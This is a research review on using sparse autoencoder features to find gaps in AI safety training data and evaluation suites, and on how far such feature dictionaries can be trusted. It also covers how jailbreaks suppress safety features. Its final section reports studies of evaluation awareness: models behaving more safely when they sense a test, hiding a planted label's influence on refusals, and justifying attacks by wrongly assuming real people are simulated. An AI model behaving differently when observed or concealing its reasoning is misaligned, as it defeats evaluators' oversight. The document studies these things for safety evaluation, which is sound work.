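Most of the evidence about SAE features so far comes from comparing existing datasets. If benchmarks with more varied features also give more informative results, that could be because they are larger or better written. An intervention can rule out some of these explanations. Researchers list the features that a dataset never activates and write examples that activate them. They then train one copy of a model with those examples and a second copy with the same number of other examples. If the first copy behaves better, the amount of data can't be the reason.

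The new examples may still differ from the others in topic, length or quality, so the result depends heavily on which comparison data the researchers choose. Three projects from 2026 made such comparisons, all using training data rather than test suites.

### Writing safety data for missing features

*Qwen-Scope*, whose benchmark footprints the previous section described, also uses SAE features to create safety training data. The Qwen team assumes that a model learns about many harmful topics before it is trained to refuse. If so, safety training built from broad categories may miss rare topics that the model represents internally but doesn't handle safely.

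The team worked with Qwen3-8B and an SAE of about 65,000 features. A judge model used each feature's label to score the feature's relevance to safety training from 0 to 1, and features above a threshold became the targets. The team then ran a sample of WildJailbreak, an existing safety dataset, through the model and prioritised the targets that no example activated.

For each target, GPT-4 turned the label into a direct request and then rewrote it in the style of a jailbreak. Another model, usually GPT-3.5, wrote the answer for Qwen to imitate, refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The team then ran each new prompt through Qwen3-8B and kept it only if the target feature fired. The resulting dataset covered 99.74% of the targets, while the same number of synthetic safety examples written without targets left a substantial share of the features uncovered. This difference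 is expected, since the team wrote examples for each target and discarded those that missed. The result does show that a language model can write text to activate almost any chosen safety feature, but the Qwen team acknowledges that coverage alone doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

### What the gain in accuracy consists of

The team trained copies of the model on general instructions plus various safety datasets, then tested them on harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's test set.

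| Safety training data | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 40,000 existing examples | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
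| 200,000 existing examples | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50% |

Safety accuracy in every row is 100 minus the average of the two error rates. For the random and the feature-driven examples, respectively, that gives

$$100-\frac{20.0+36.0}{2}=72.00 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100-\frac{24.0+20.5}{2}=77.75$$

The difference of 5.75 points breaks down as

$$\frac{36.0-20.5}{2}-\frac{24.0-20.0}{2}=7.75-2.00=5.75$$

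The gain therefore comes entirely from fewer wrongful refusals. Attacks succeeded more often, which lowered the score by two points. The Qwen team describes the result as better safety, but the stated aim was to make the model refuse in rare dangerous situations that ordinary data misses, and the table shows no evidence of that. The accuracy formula also treats a harmful answer and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad, although a developer worried about weapons would consider the harmful answer worse.

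The rise in successful attacks could easily be chance. Every error rate in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests 200 prompts of each kind. If so, successful attacks rose from 40 to 48, while wrongful refusals fell from 72 to 41. The fall in refusals is much harder to attribute to the choice of test prompts, although another training run might give a different figure. In the last row of the table, 200,000 existing examples gave almost the same error rates as the feature-driven mixture of 8,000, so the method saves data.

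It is less clear that filling gaps produced the saving. The random synthetic examples had no target feature and did not have to pass the check that a feature fired. A closer comparison would give the same generator labels of safety features that the existing data already covered, and apply the same check. If those examples worked equally well, the benefit would come from writing about specific topics rather than from filling gaps. The team also reports only overall error rates. Separate results for prompts on the previously missing topics would show whether the new data changed behaviour on those topics.

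### Feature activation coverage

*Less is Enough* applies a similar recipe to four tasks and includes more controls. It defines missing features by comparison with an anchor set, a collection of texts that represents the task. GPT-4o-mini first picks the features relevant to the task. If $F_{\text{anchor}}$ contains the relevant features that fire on at least one anchor text, and $F_{\text{data}}$ contains those that fire on the training data, then feature activation coverage is

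$$\text{FAC}=\frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}$$

The missing features are those in $F_{\text{anchor}}$ but not in $F_{\text{data}}$. With an anchor set, researchers don't need to cover dictionary entries that never fire on realistic text. But a topic absent from the anchor set can never count as missing.

The researchers mostly used Llama 3.1 8B to measure features and to write examples. For each missing feature, the model wrote a few texts from the feature's label. The researchers then showed the model the texts that activated the feature most and least, and asked for more. For example, one feature responded to questions about cheating in exams, and the model wrote new requests for ways to cheat without getting caught. In detecting toxic requests, this two-step method reached 81.8% coverage, compared with 69.6% when the model worked from the label alone. Those figures count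 any activation above zero, and with a threshold of 2, the two-step method reached only 40.7%.

The table compares the feature-driven training data with data from the best of seven other methods, each limited to the same number of examples.

| Task and measure | Starting point | Best other method | Feature-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests (area under the precision–recall curve) | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
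| Predicting which answer people prefer (accuracy) | 62.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Steering sycophancy | 16.7 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Steering survival instinct | −2.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| Following instructions (win rate against GPT-4 Turbo) | 1.8 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations to strengthen or weaken a trait, and the score is the difference in accuracy between adding and subtracting that direction. The impressive-looking steering results are weak evidence about coverage because the researchers kept only three synthetic examples for that task. The lead in toxicity detection is also weak evidence, because it is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. The gain in instruction following, from 2,000 examples, is much more convincing.

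Across the synthetic datasets, FAC correlated with performance on every task, from 0.72 for instruction following to 0.95 for toxicity detection. Measures based on the text alone did worse on toxicity. The share of distinct words correlated at about −0.58, and the best text measure, which reflects how evenly word pairs are distributed, reached about 0.57. This comparison, which Ren and colleagues did not make for neuron coverage, favours measures taken from inside the model. However, each dataset supplies only one data point, so a few methods largely determine the correlations.

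The researchers therefore varied coverage directly by writing examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing features. In one version of the experiment, every dataset had 200 examples, and performance on toxicity detection still rose with coverage. Adding examples without increasing coverage helped only slightly. This is the best evidence in any of the three projects that breadth of features matters in itself, because all the datasets came from the same generator and targeted relevant missing features. The effect was modest. Covering all of the missing features instead of 30% of them raised the score from 45.6 to 49.1 when the researchers trained only the model's final classification layer.

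Another control comes closer to separating the feature dictionary from the choice of features within it.

| Basis for the new examples | Toxicity detection score |
|---|---|
| No new examples | 39.0 |
| Under-represented clusters of ordinary activations | 45.6 |
| SAE features picked at random | 50.6 |
| Missing SAE features relevant to the task | 62.6 |

Random features produced about half of the 23.6-point gain. The other half came from choosing features that were both relevant and missing from the data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two properties. Examples written for random features will often be off topic. As with *Qwen-Scope*, a better control would use relevant features that the data already covered.

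The missing features were also not specific to one model. Examples based on Llama's features raised the toxicity score of Mistral 7B from 27.7 to 47.2 and that of Qwen2 7B from 51.4 to 68.2. Qwen2 gained more from Llama's features than from its own, by 1.6 to 5.1 points depending on which model wrote the examples. This is useful for anyone whose model has no SAE, but it suggests that the features served mainly as a detailed list of topics. If they had identified gaps specific to Qwen2, its own features should have worked best. Gains on mathematics and programming were at most about 1.5 points, and the researchers suspect that features from a single layer capture too little in these areas.

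### Choosing 2,400 safety examples

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used features mainly to select prompts from existing collections. Its dataset, Less is Safer, has 2,400 examples.

They identified safety features by frequency, without reading labels. If feature $j$ fires on a share $p_j$ of the prompts in a safety collection and a share $q_j$ of ordinary instructions, its score is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

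$$\text{score}(j)=\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}-\log\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}$$

Any feature with a positive score counts as safety-related. This loose rule selected 54,390 features, or 70% of all those that fire on TRIDENT-Edge, a collection of harmful requests. Most of the 50 highest-scoring features concern subjects such as weapons or sexual violence, but one is labelled as being about pedicures.

For comparison, Li and colleagues had a language model read the labels of 129,130 features, and it marked 11,470 as related to safety. They used this list to build a second dataset. Only 14% of the features that the frequency rule had selected for TRIDENT-Edge were on the list.

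The selection program picks one prompt at a time, always the one that adds the most new safety features per word. It divides by length because long prompts activate more features. The program chose 1,200 harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge and 1,200 harmless but suspicious-looking ones from another collection. A language model then rewrote the harmless prompts until a safety filter flagged them while a judge model still rated them acceptable. One of these prompts is a question about how to track a public official's appearances to voice disapproval at them.

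The next table averages the unsafe answers over six sets of harmful prompts and the refusals over five sets of harmless ones.

| Training data | Llama 3.1: unsafe answers | Llama 3.1: harmless prompts refused | Qwen3.5: unsafe answers | Qwen3.5: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer (2,400) | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| Same method with the 11,470 features (2,400) | 4.5% | 39.1% | 8.9% | 18.8% |
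| Random TRIDENT-Edge (2,400) | 2.3% | 52.1% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| All of TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| Random WildJailbreak (2,400) | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| All of WildJailbreak (262,000) | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that their dataset gives the best balance between safety and usefulness, and their combined score supports this. But compared with a random sample of TRIDENT-Edge, it roughly doubled the rate of unsafe answers while cutting wrongful refusals by about half. *Qwen-Scope* had the same pattern. The likely cause in Li and colleagues' experiment is that half of their dataset teaches the model to answer harmless requests, while TRIDENT-Edge contains no such examples. WildJailbreak does contain them, and the new dataset led to fewer errors of both kinds than either a random sample of WildJailbreak or the full collection,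 though sometimes only slightly fewer.

In a further test without the difference in composition, Li and colleagues trained Llama on 2,400 TRIDENT-Edge examples from the safety half of their method alone. The model gave unsafe answers 2.1% of the time and refused 56.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.3% and 52.1% after training on the random sample of the same size from TRIDENT-Edge. In this comparison, choosing prompts by feature coverage made almost no difference to safety and slightly increased wrongful refusals.

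Another experiment gave more favourable results. Li and colleagues used five methods to select 1,200 prompts each from a sister collection, TRIDENT-Core, and trained Llama on each selection. The figures are averages over the same six sets of harmful prompts.

| How the 1,200 prompts were chosen | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 13.1% |
| To cover as few safety features as possible | 13.2% |
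| From clusters of similar texts | 12.2% |
| To add the most new safety features | 10.9% |
| To add the most new safety features per word | 8.9% |

Selecting prompts for new features per word clearly beat random selection at equal size. The low-coverage set did about as well as the random one, although it should have done noticeably worse if coverage drives the result. This weakens Li and colleagues' claim that the set's poor result supports coverage. Adding the most new features without regard to length should give the highest coverage, yet it came second, and on three of the six sets it produced more unsafe answers than random selection. Per-word selection may have won because short prompts with an obvious harmful purpose are good training examples, which a random selection of equally short prompts would test. This experiment also used a much lower learning rate than the main one, and Li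 and colleagues give no refusal rates for it, so we don't know whether the trained models refuse more harmless requests.

### Training examples and tests do different jobs

A training example is useful if learning from it improves the model's behaviour on other prompts, whereas a test is useful if it shows how the model behaves now. A single prompt that made the office assistant delete records would be a very useful test, even though adding it to the training data might change the model's behaviour very little.

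Training examples also include an answer, and some of their effect comes from the model copying it. In the harmless half of Li and colleagues' dataset, 65% of the answers end with a hope that the response helps. After training, Llama ended 20% of its safe answers to one set of jailbreaks this way, while models trained only on harmful prompts with safe answers never did. Llama had learned a style of answering along with whatever it learned about safety. A test prompt has no such answer, so gains from training may overstate what the same prompt would add to a test suite.

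The method of writing prompts carries over to safety evaluations. An evaluator could use a sample of ordinary conversations as the anchor set, find features that fire in those conversations but never in the test suite, and write tests for them. It is still worth checking that each test activates its intended feature, because prompts written from feature labels often don't, and the labels can be wrong.

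The "fictional scenario" feature already fires in all 12 of the office assistant's tests, so the evaluator would have to reverse the check and look for prompts on which the feature stays inactive. *Less is Enough* already produces something close to this in its pairs of texts, where one text activates a feature strongly and the other weakly. Keeping both texts in each pair as tests would give two-sided coverage.

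### An experiment with suites of equal size

None of the three projects tested whether a suite with higher feature coverage finds more failures than another suite of the same size. To test this, researchers could collect tens of thousands of prompts relevant to one kind of misbehaviour, including some from ordinary use. They would run the model several times on each prompt and score its behaviour. They would then use each selection method to choose 200 prompts from a random half of the pool, without using the scores. The methods should include random choice, a scenario grid, clusters of similar texts, and presence-only and two-sided feature coverage. All the suites should have similar prompt lengths, since long prompts activate more features. The researchers would then compare the number of failures and the number of distinct kinds of failure in each suite.

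Software researchers already run experiments of this form. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares ways of choosing 200 tests for models that analyse code, with 30 runs of each. On the task of recognising duplicated code, random selection found about 41 failures, while another strategy often found more than 90. On a different task, the best strategy was guided by how unusual each input's activations were, and it found 126 failures. Internal signals can therefore help find failures, but this one rates inputs individually and doesn't measure what a suite is missing. The strategies that best estimated a model's accuracy did not always find the most failures, so researchers would need to measure failures directly.

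The size of the suite can also affect which method works best. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) measures the share of known faulty programs that a suite catches as each input is added. The first random input caught 65% of the faulty programs that random inputs eventually caught, but from the sixth onwards each one added only about 0.4 percentage points to the share. Tests written by a coding agent were still adding about 2.6 points each at that stage. An experiment on safety suites should therefore compare the methods at several sizes.

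The pool should also contain a factor that the scenario grid leaves out, because finding unlisted factors is the main reason to use internal features. Suppose 10% of the office-assistant prompts in the pool name a real company, and the grid covers only setting, stakes and review. A suite with one random prompt per cell catches the failure if at least one of the three vulnerable cells happens to get a real company, which has a probability of

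$$1-0.9^3\approx 27\%$$

Now add the two-sided rule and assume that the dictionary has a reliable "fictional scenario" feature. The rule changes the suite only if all 12 prompts name invented companies, which happens 28% of the time. Replacing one of them with a real-company prompt from the same cell, chosen at random, catches the failure in 3 cases out of 12. The overall probability rises to

$$0.27+0.28\times\frac{3}{12}\approx 34\%$$

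Two-sided coverage would help only a little here, because the failure also requires high stakes and no review. A rule that covers combinations of three features would catch it every time. Telling 34% from 27% reliably would take roughly 700 suites of each kind. This is feasible because, once researchers have scored every prompt in the pool and recorded its features, they can draw more suites without running the model again. They would still need to repeat the experiment with other models and other kinds of misbehaviour, since even thousands of suites from one pool depend on the same prompts.

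## How far the feature dictionary can be trusted

The last calculation assumed that the SAE has a reliable feature for fictional scenarios, which an evaluator can't take for granted. Faults in the feature dictionary distort measured coverage in two ways. With false coverage, a suite appears to have tested something it hasn't, which can hide a failure. With a false gap, the suite appears to have missed something that it did test, or that makes no difference, which only wastes the evaluator's time.

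| Fault | Effect on the coverage figure |
|---|---|
| The dictionary lacks a concept | False coverage, because the concept can never appear on the list of missing features |
| It splits one concept into many features | False gaps, if the finer distinctions don't matter |
| A specific feature absorbs a general one | False gaps, or false coverage under the two-sided rule |
| Features change when someone retrains the SAE | Either |
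| A label is wrong | Either |
| The layer is a poor choice | Mostly false coverage, as with a missing concept |
| The threshold is too low or too high | False coverage if too low, false gaps if too high |

### A percentage that moves while the tests stay the same

Suppose a suite activates 9,000 of the 10,000 features in a dictionary, so its coverage is 90%. The evaluator then switches to a larger SAE for the same model. Larger dictionaries tend to split features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mathematics feature that splits into separate features for algebra, geometry and so on. Larger dictionaries can also include rarer concepts.

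Suppose the suite covers 2,000 common features, a new dictionary splits each of them into ten, and the suite reaches all 20,000 resulting features. The new dictionary also adds 12,000 rare features, none of which the suite reaches, and leaves the old dictionary's other 8,000 features unchanged.

| Dictionary | Features | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| With the splits only | 28,000 | 27,000 | 96% |
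| With the rare features only | 22,000 | 9,000 | 41% |
| With both | 40,000 | 27,000 | 67.5% |

The tests and the model are the same in every row, so a target such as "at least 90% of features" is meaningless unless it specifies the dictionary. Otherwise, a developer could meet the target by choosing a dictionary that gives high enough coverage.

The choice of dictionary can even change which of two suites ranks higher. A second suite might cover only 8,500 of the original features, including all the common ones, but cover 3,000 of the rare ones as well. It would score 85% on the original dictionary, five points below the first suite, and 74% on the larger one, about six points above it.

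The gaps that appear when features split are sometimes real. If a suite contains algebra but no geometry, mathematics is covered under the small dictionary, but geometry is missing under the large one. That gap is real in a mathematics benchmark but doesn't matter in a test of whether an office assistant deletes records.

### Concepts without a feature of their own

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so nobody can check directly what a dictionary lacks. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Some of these are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and most belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only if a more general one does. They trained SAEs with only 4,096 features on these activations, because they expect a real model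 to have more concepts than any SAE has features.

The SAE had only 4,096 features, so at least 12,288 of the known features, or three quarters, had no SAE feature to themselves. A suite that activated every SAE feature would score 100%, but an evaluator would learn very little about whether the suite had tested the known features without one of their own.

The SAE features were also imperfect detectors of the concepts they did match. The best type of SAE reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 would mean that each feature fires exactly when its concept is present. Simple classifiers trained on labeled examples averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations did contain the information. Letting more features fire at once made the SAEs miss fewer occurrences of a concept but raise more false alarms. A coverage measurement using these SAEs would therefore mark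 fewer tested concepts as missing but more untested concepts as covered.

False alarms are a bigger problem for coverage than for most other uses of an SAE, because one activation is enough to count a feature as covered. If a feature fires wrongly on one prompt in 1,000, then a suite of 1,000 prompts that never touches the concept will still cover the feature with a probability of

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

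These tests are a best case in one respect. SAEs are built on the assumption that every concept is a direction, which is true of the artificial features by design but may not be true of everything in a real model. It is hard to say whether the tests are realistic in other respects because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge, nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated.

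### Absorption can defeat the two-sided rule

Chanin and colleagues studied features that seem to detect a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B. One of them fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A narrower feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included a component of "starts with S". Switching off the narrower feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but made little difference once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

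They call this feature absorption, and it happens because training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one feature to carry both pieces of information instead of two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. These SAEs date from 2024 or earlier, but the newer designs in the synthetic tests, which also included hierarchies, still fell well short of perfect detection.

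Under the presence-only rule, absorption creates false gaps. If "short" is the only word starting with S in a suite, the suite seems to contain no such word. Under the two-sided rule, absorption can also make a real gap look covered, which is worse. Suppose the office assistant's SAE has a general feature for fictional scenarios and a narrower one for invented hospitals, which has absorbed the general one. All 12 prompts name invented companies, but the general feature doesn't activate on the four hospital prompts, so the suite seems to include scenarios that aren't fictional.

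| "Fictional scenario" feature | Tests with it present | Tests with it absent | Two-sided coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable feature | 12 | 0 | not covered |
| Feature with absorption | 8 | 4 | covered |

The feature drops off the list of those that fire in every test, so the evaluator loses the best chance of noticing that the suite still contains no real companies.

Occasional random misses have a similar effect. If the feature fails to fire on 5% of fictional prompts, there is a 46% chance ($1-0.95^{12}$) that at least one of the 12 tests will appear to lack it. In a suite of 200 prompts, at least one miss is practically certain. An evaluator should therefore list the features that fire in at least, say, 90% of the tests, rather than only those that fire in all of them. This would deal with random misses, but not with absorption on a third of the prompts.

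### Retraining the SAE

If an SAE uncovered a model's true list of concepts, training it again should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in another, and counted it as shared if two matching methods picked the same counterpart and both found a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means an identical direction).

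On Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, they shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were not noise. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well when it would fire.

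SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the feature values were more stable than those that keep only the $k$ largest values, the type the Qwen team used to compare benchmarks. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less, so an evaluator who uses a larger one to include rarer concepts gets a less reproducible list.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Their dictionaries were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's and their matching rule was less strict, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The unstable features were more likely to respond to surface details such as fragments of words, and removing them damaged the model's predictions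 much less than removing the stable ones.

The unstable features of different SAEs also occupied much the same region of the activation space, so retraining seems to divide that region differently. This is reassuring for identifying which information a model represents, but less helpful for measuring coverage, which counts individual features. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A test suite is most likely to miss features that rarely fire, so unstable features are probably overrepresented in a list of missing features.

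Good reconstruction of the activations doesn't guarantee a reproducible dictionary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

| Training tokens | Features closely matching the reference, ReLU SAE | Features closely matching the reference, BatchTopK SAE |
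|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

All of these SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference did. Yet in one pair of features that both matching methods agreed on, the feature from the smallest training set responded to medical words and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking whether features are reproducible before studying them individually. Bohacek and colleagues ran robustness checks on their lists of benchmark gaps, but did not retrain the SAE on the same model in any of them.

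### Labels and thresholds

An evaluator acts on a feature's label, which can be wrong even if the feature is stable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a label for each of the roughly 32,000 features in a dictionary, then tested how well each label distinguished 100 texts that activated the feature from 100 that didn't. The labels scored 0.72 on average, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of them scored below 0.62.

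A feature label that is too broad makes an evaluation seem to cover more than it does. If a feature labelled "requests for weapons" responds only to the word "bomb", a single question about bombs will seem to cover the whole subject. The same mistake makes a subject seem to be missing when the feature does not activate, as with the "trigonometry" feature in the audit of benchmarks.

Changing the activation threshold can affect measured coverage as much as changing the dictionary. In *Less is Enough*, raising the threshold from 0 to 2 halved the coverage of the same synthetic data. Features also differ in how strongly they usually fire, so any single threshold will be too low for some and too high for others. Setting each feature's threshold based on its activations on ordinary text would help, but the evaluator would then have to choose the text.

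### Choosing a dictionary by benchmark

One way to try to avoid these problems is to pick the SAE that scores best on a standard test, usually SAEBench, a collection of measures of SAE quality. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by scoring the same SAE repeatedly, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with the truth on synthetic data.

Two of the measures failed badly. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether switching off a few features can remove a classifier's bias, such as treating "male" as a sign of "doctor". On synthetic data, it scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether switching off the features for one category leaves the other categories alone. In most of its versions, scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse.

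The other measures did better, but most could not separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, and Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction can be good even when most features don't match those of a better-trained SAE. The most reliable measure of feature quality was a test that used classification tasks from 113 datasets. An older version used five.

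The audit also affects some of the evidence about training data. Ghosh and colleagues report that Targeted Probe Perturbation hardly changes with the amount of data, but this may reflect a weakness in the measure rather than the quality of the smaller SAEs. Their figures for matching features don't depend on SAEBench.

### No single safety feature

A feature labelled "refusal" or "deception" may control only part of the related safety behaviour. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, tested how much such features control. They ranked the SAE features of Gemma 2 9B by how closely each matched the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, switched some of them off, and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent.

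Switching off the most closely aligned feature led to such answers on at most 4% of the prompts that the model normally refuses. The average effect of one top-ranked feature was below 0.2 percentage points, and substantial effects required hundreds of features. A test that activates one "refusal" feature therefore reaches only a small part of what produces refusals, so counting the concept as covered would overstate the test's coverage.

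Switching off 800 features produced harmful, coherent answers 7.5% of the time at layer 10 and 29% of the time at layer 30. Someone measuring coverage at layer 10 might therefore be counting features with much less influence on the behaviour.

Luo and colleagues also tested the claim that SAE features allow more precise control than an ordinary direction in the activations. When they applied the direction only at the layer containing the features, it had a larger effect than the features at all three strengths they compared. When they spread the direction across all layers, the features changed the model's behaviour more for the same total disturbance. The features also had a big advantage over the spread-out direction on Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Gemma, but Luo and colleagues didn't run the fairer, single-layer comparison on these models.

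These results complicate the earlier suggestion to check for empty coverage by suppressing a feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The concept may still matter if the behaviour stays the same, because other features may also represent it. When a large group of features is suppressed, a change in behaviour may come from general damage to the model. Suppressing 1,600 randomly chosen features cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 70% to 38%. Suppressing 3,200 refusal-related features made most of the output incoherent, and an automated judge still labelled some of the incoherent text as unsafe. The check therefore needs a random group of features for comparison and a test of whether the output still makes sense.

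### Features that go quiet

All the coverage measures so far look mainly for features that a test switches on, but some safety failures may depend on features that it switches off. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared a model's features on the same harmful request alone and within a jailbreak. They looked only at the words of the request, which are identical in both versions.

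On Llama 3.1 8B, all 25 features ranked as most relevant were weaker in the jailbreak version, and most didn't fire at all. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request activates, rather than by introducing new ones.

Presence-only coverage does not detect when a prompt suppresses a feature. Suppose feature $i$ fires on a plain request $p$ but not on $q$, the same request inside a jailbreak. If the suite already contains $p$, the feature is covered, and adding $q$ does not change its coverage. An evaluator who removed $q$ as redundant would lose the only test of the model's behaviour with the feature suppressed.

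The two-sided rule doesn't help much either. It asks for a test in which the feature is absent, but a bread recipe would do, since most features are silent on most texts. What matters is that the feature is silent where it would normally fire. A better unit would be a pair of tests that contain the same request, with the activations read only from the words they share:

$$g_i(p)>\delta \quad\text{and}\quad g_i(q)\le\delta$$

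A feature would count as covered for suppression if at least one pair in the suite met both conditions. The evaluator would have to write each request in more than one setting, but this would also make the behavioural results easier to compare.

Assogba and colleagues ignored the text around the request, so jailbreaks may well activate new features that their analysis missed. That would fit Zhou and colleagues' result that jailbreaks activate neurons that ordinary queries don't. Assogba and colleagues also examined suppressed features in detail in only one model, so it's unclear how general the pattern is.

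Labels would have been a poor guide to these features. One label was about legal limits on free speech, which seems related to refusing requests, but others were about music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java programming. An evaluator who used a language model to pick safety-related features by label would probably have discarded most of these features.

### What an imperfect dictionary is good for

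Defenders of SAEs can accept most of this. Peng, Movva and colleagues state their position in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). On this view, a dictionary can be useful without being complete or unique, because it only has to suggest ideas that people can then check by other means. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a definitive list of what the model uses.

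*BehaviorBox* (2025) is an example of this approach. It trains an SAE on representations of words in context, combined with the probabilities that language models give those words, to find specific kinds of text on which one model does better than another. A researcher can test each suggestion by collecting more text of that kind and comparing the models again. The discovery that MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis followed the same approach.

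Assogba and colleagues' results support using the features for more than discovery. Restoring the suppressed features made four models more resistant to jailbreaks, generally with less damage to their other abilities than shifting the ordinary activations did. The researchers chose the features by statistical tests on pairs of prompts and ignored the labels. Luo and colleagues found that strengthening refusals in Gemma 2 9B with an ordinary direction did less damage than SAE features did, but they selected features by a different method. How researchers choose the features may matter more than whether they come from an SAE.

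For coverage, the defence supports using SAEs to propose new tests, but not treating high feature coverage as evidence that a test suite is complete. When the dictionary shows a false gap, someone writes a few tests and finds nothing. Nobody makes a similar check on features marked as covered, or on concepts missing from the dictionary.

Instability even helps an evaluator who is looking for possible gaps. If a third of an SAE's features appear in none of eight others, each retrained SAE can help find gaps that the others would have missed. The evaluator should combine the lists from several SAEs, including the unstable features, because a rare safety problem might appear in only one of them.

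Comparing two suites calls for the opposite approach. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from features that kept reappearing in independently trained SAEs, and it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Such a dictionary would make the comparison steadier but might leave out rare concepts. An evaluator could also repeat the comparison with several ordinary SAEs. If one suite covers more features every time, it probably reaches a wider range of what the model represents.

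## What audits of model internals found that scenario lists had missed

An imperfect feature dictionary can still suggest tests, but a suggested test is useful only if it reveals a failure that the evaluator would otherwise have missed. Several audits have looked for such failures by examining a model's internals, without calculating a coverage percentage. Some found cues that nobody had included in a list of factors.

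An early example is the activation atlas, a map of what an image classifier computes internally. In *Activation Atlas*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) recorded a network's activations on a million photographs and arranged them on a flat map, with similar activations close together. They divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture of what the network responds to there. The map can also show which cells count as evidence for a particular class.

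"Activation Atlas" compared "wok" with "frying pan" and found that cells that looked like noodles favoured "wok". Photographs of woks presumably contain noodles more often, so the association helps on ordinary test images. But pasting a picture of noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan made the network classify the pan as a wok.

Two-sided coverage would probably have missed this failure. Some test photographs contain noodles and others don't, so a noodle feature would be covered on both sides. The missing test combines noodles with a frying pan, so this is a gap in combinations, like the clown with the red nose. Carter and colleagues found the failure because a person noticed something odd on the map, which doesn't show how many other odd associations remain.

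### A cue that can be present in every test

Evaluation awareness matters more for safety because, like the invented company names in the office-assistant example, it can be present in every scenario in a grid. There is evidence that it changes behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing awareness of the test from a model's reasoning increased covert harmful behaviour, while inserting it reduced such behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an experiment in which the evaluation group METR planted fake labels in some of its tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when a label indicated that the task tested dangerous hacking abilities or that refusal was the desired behaviour, but it rarely mentioned the label's influence in its final output. Awareness can also accompany worse behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* found that the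 model often justified attacks by wrongly reasoning that real people were simulated.

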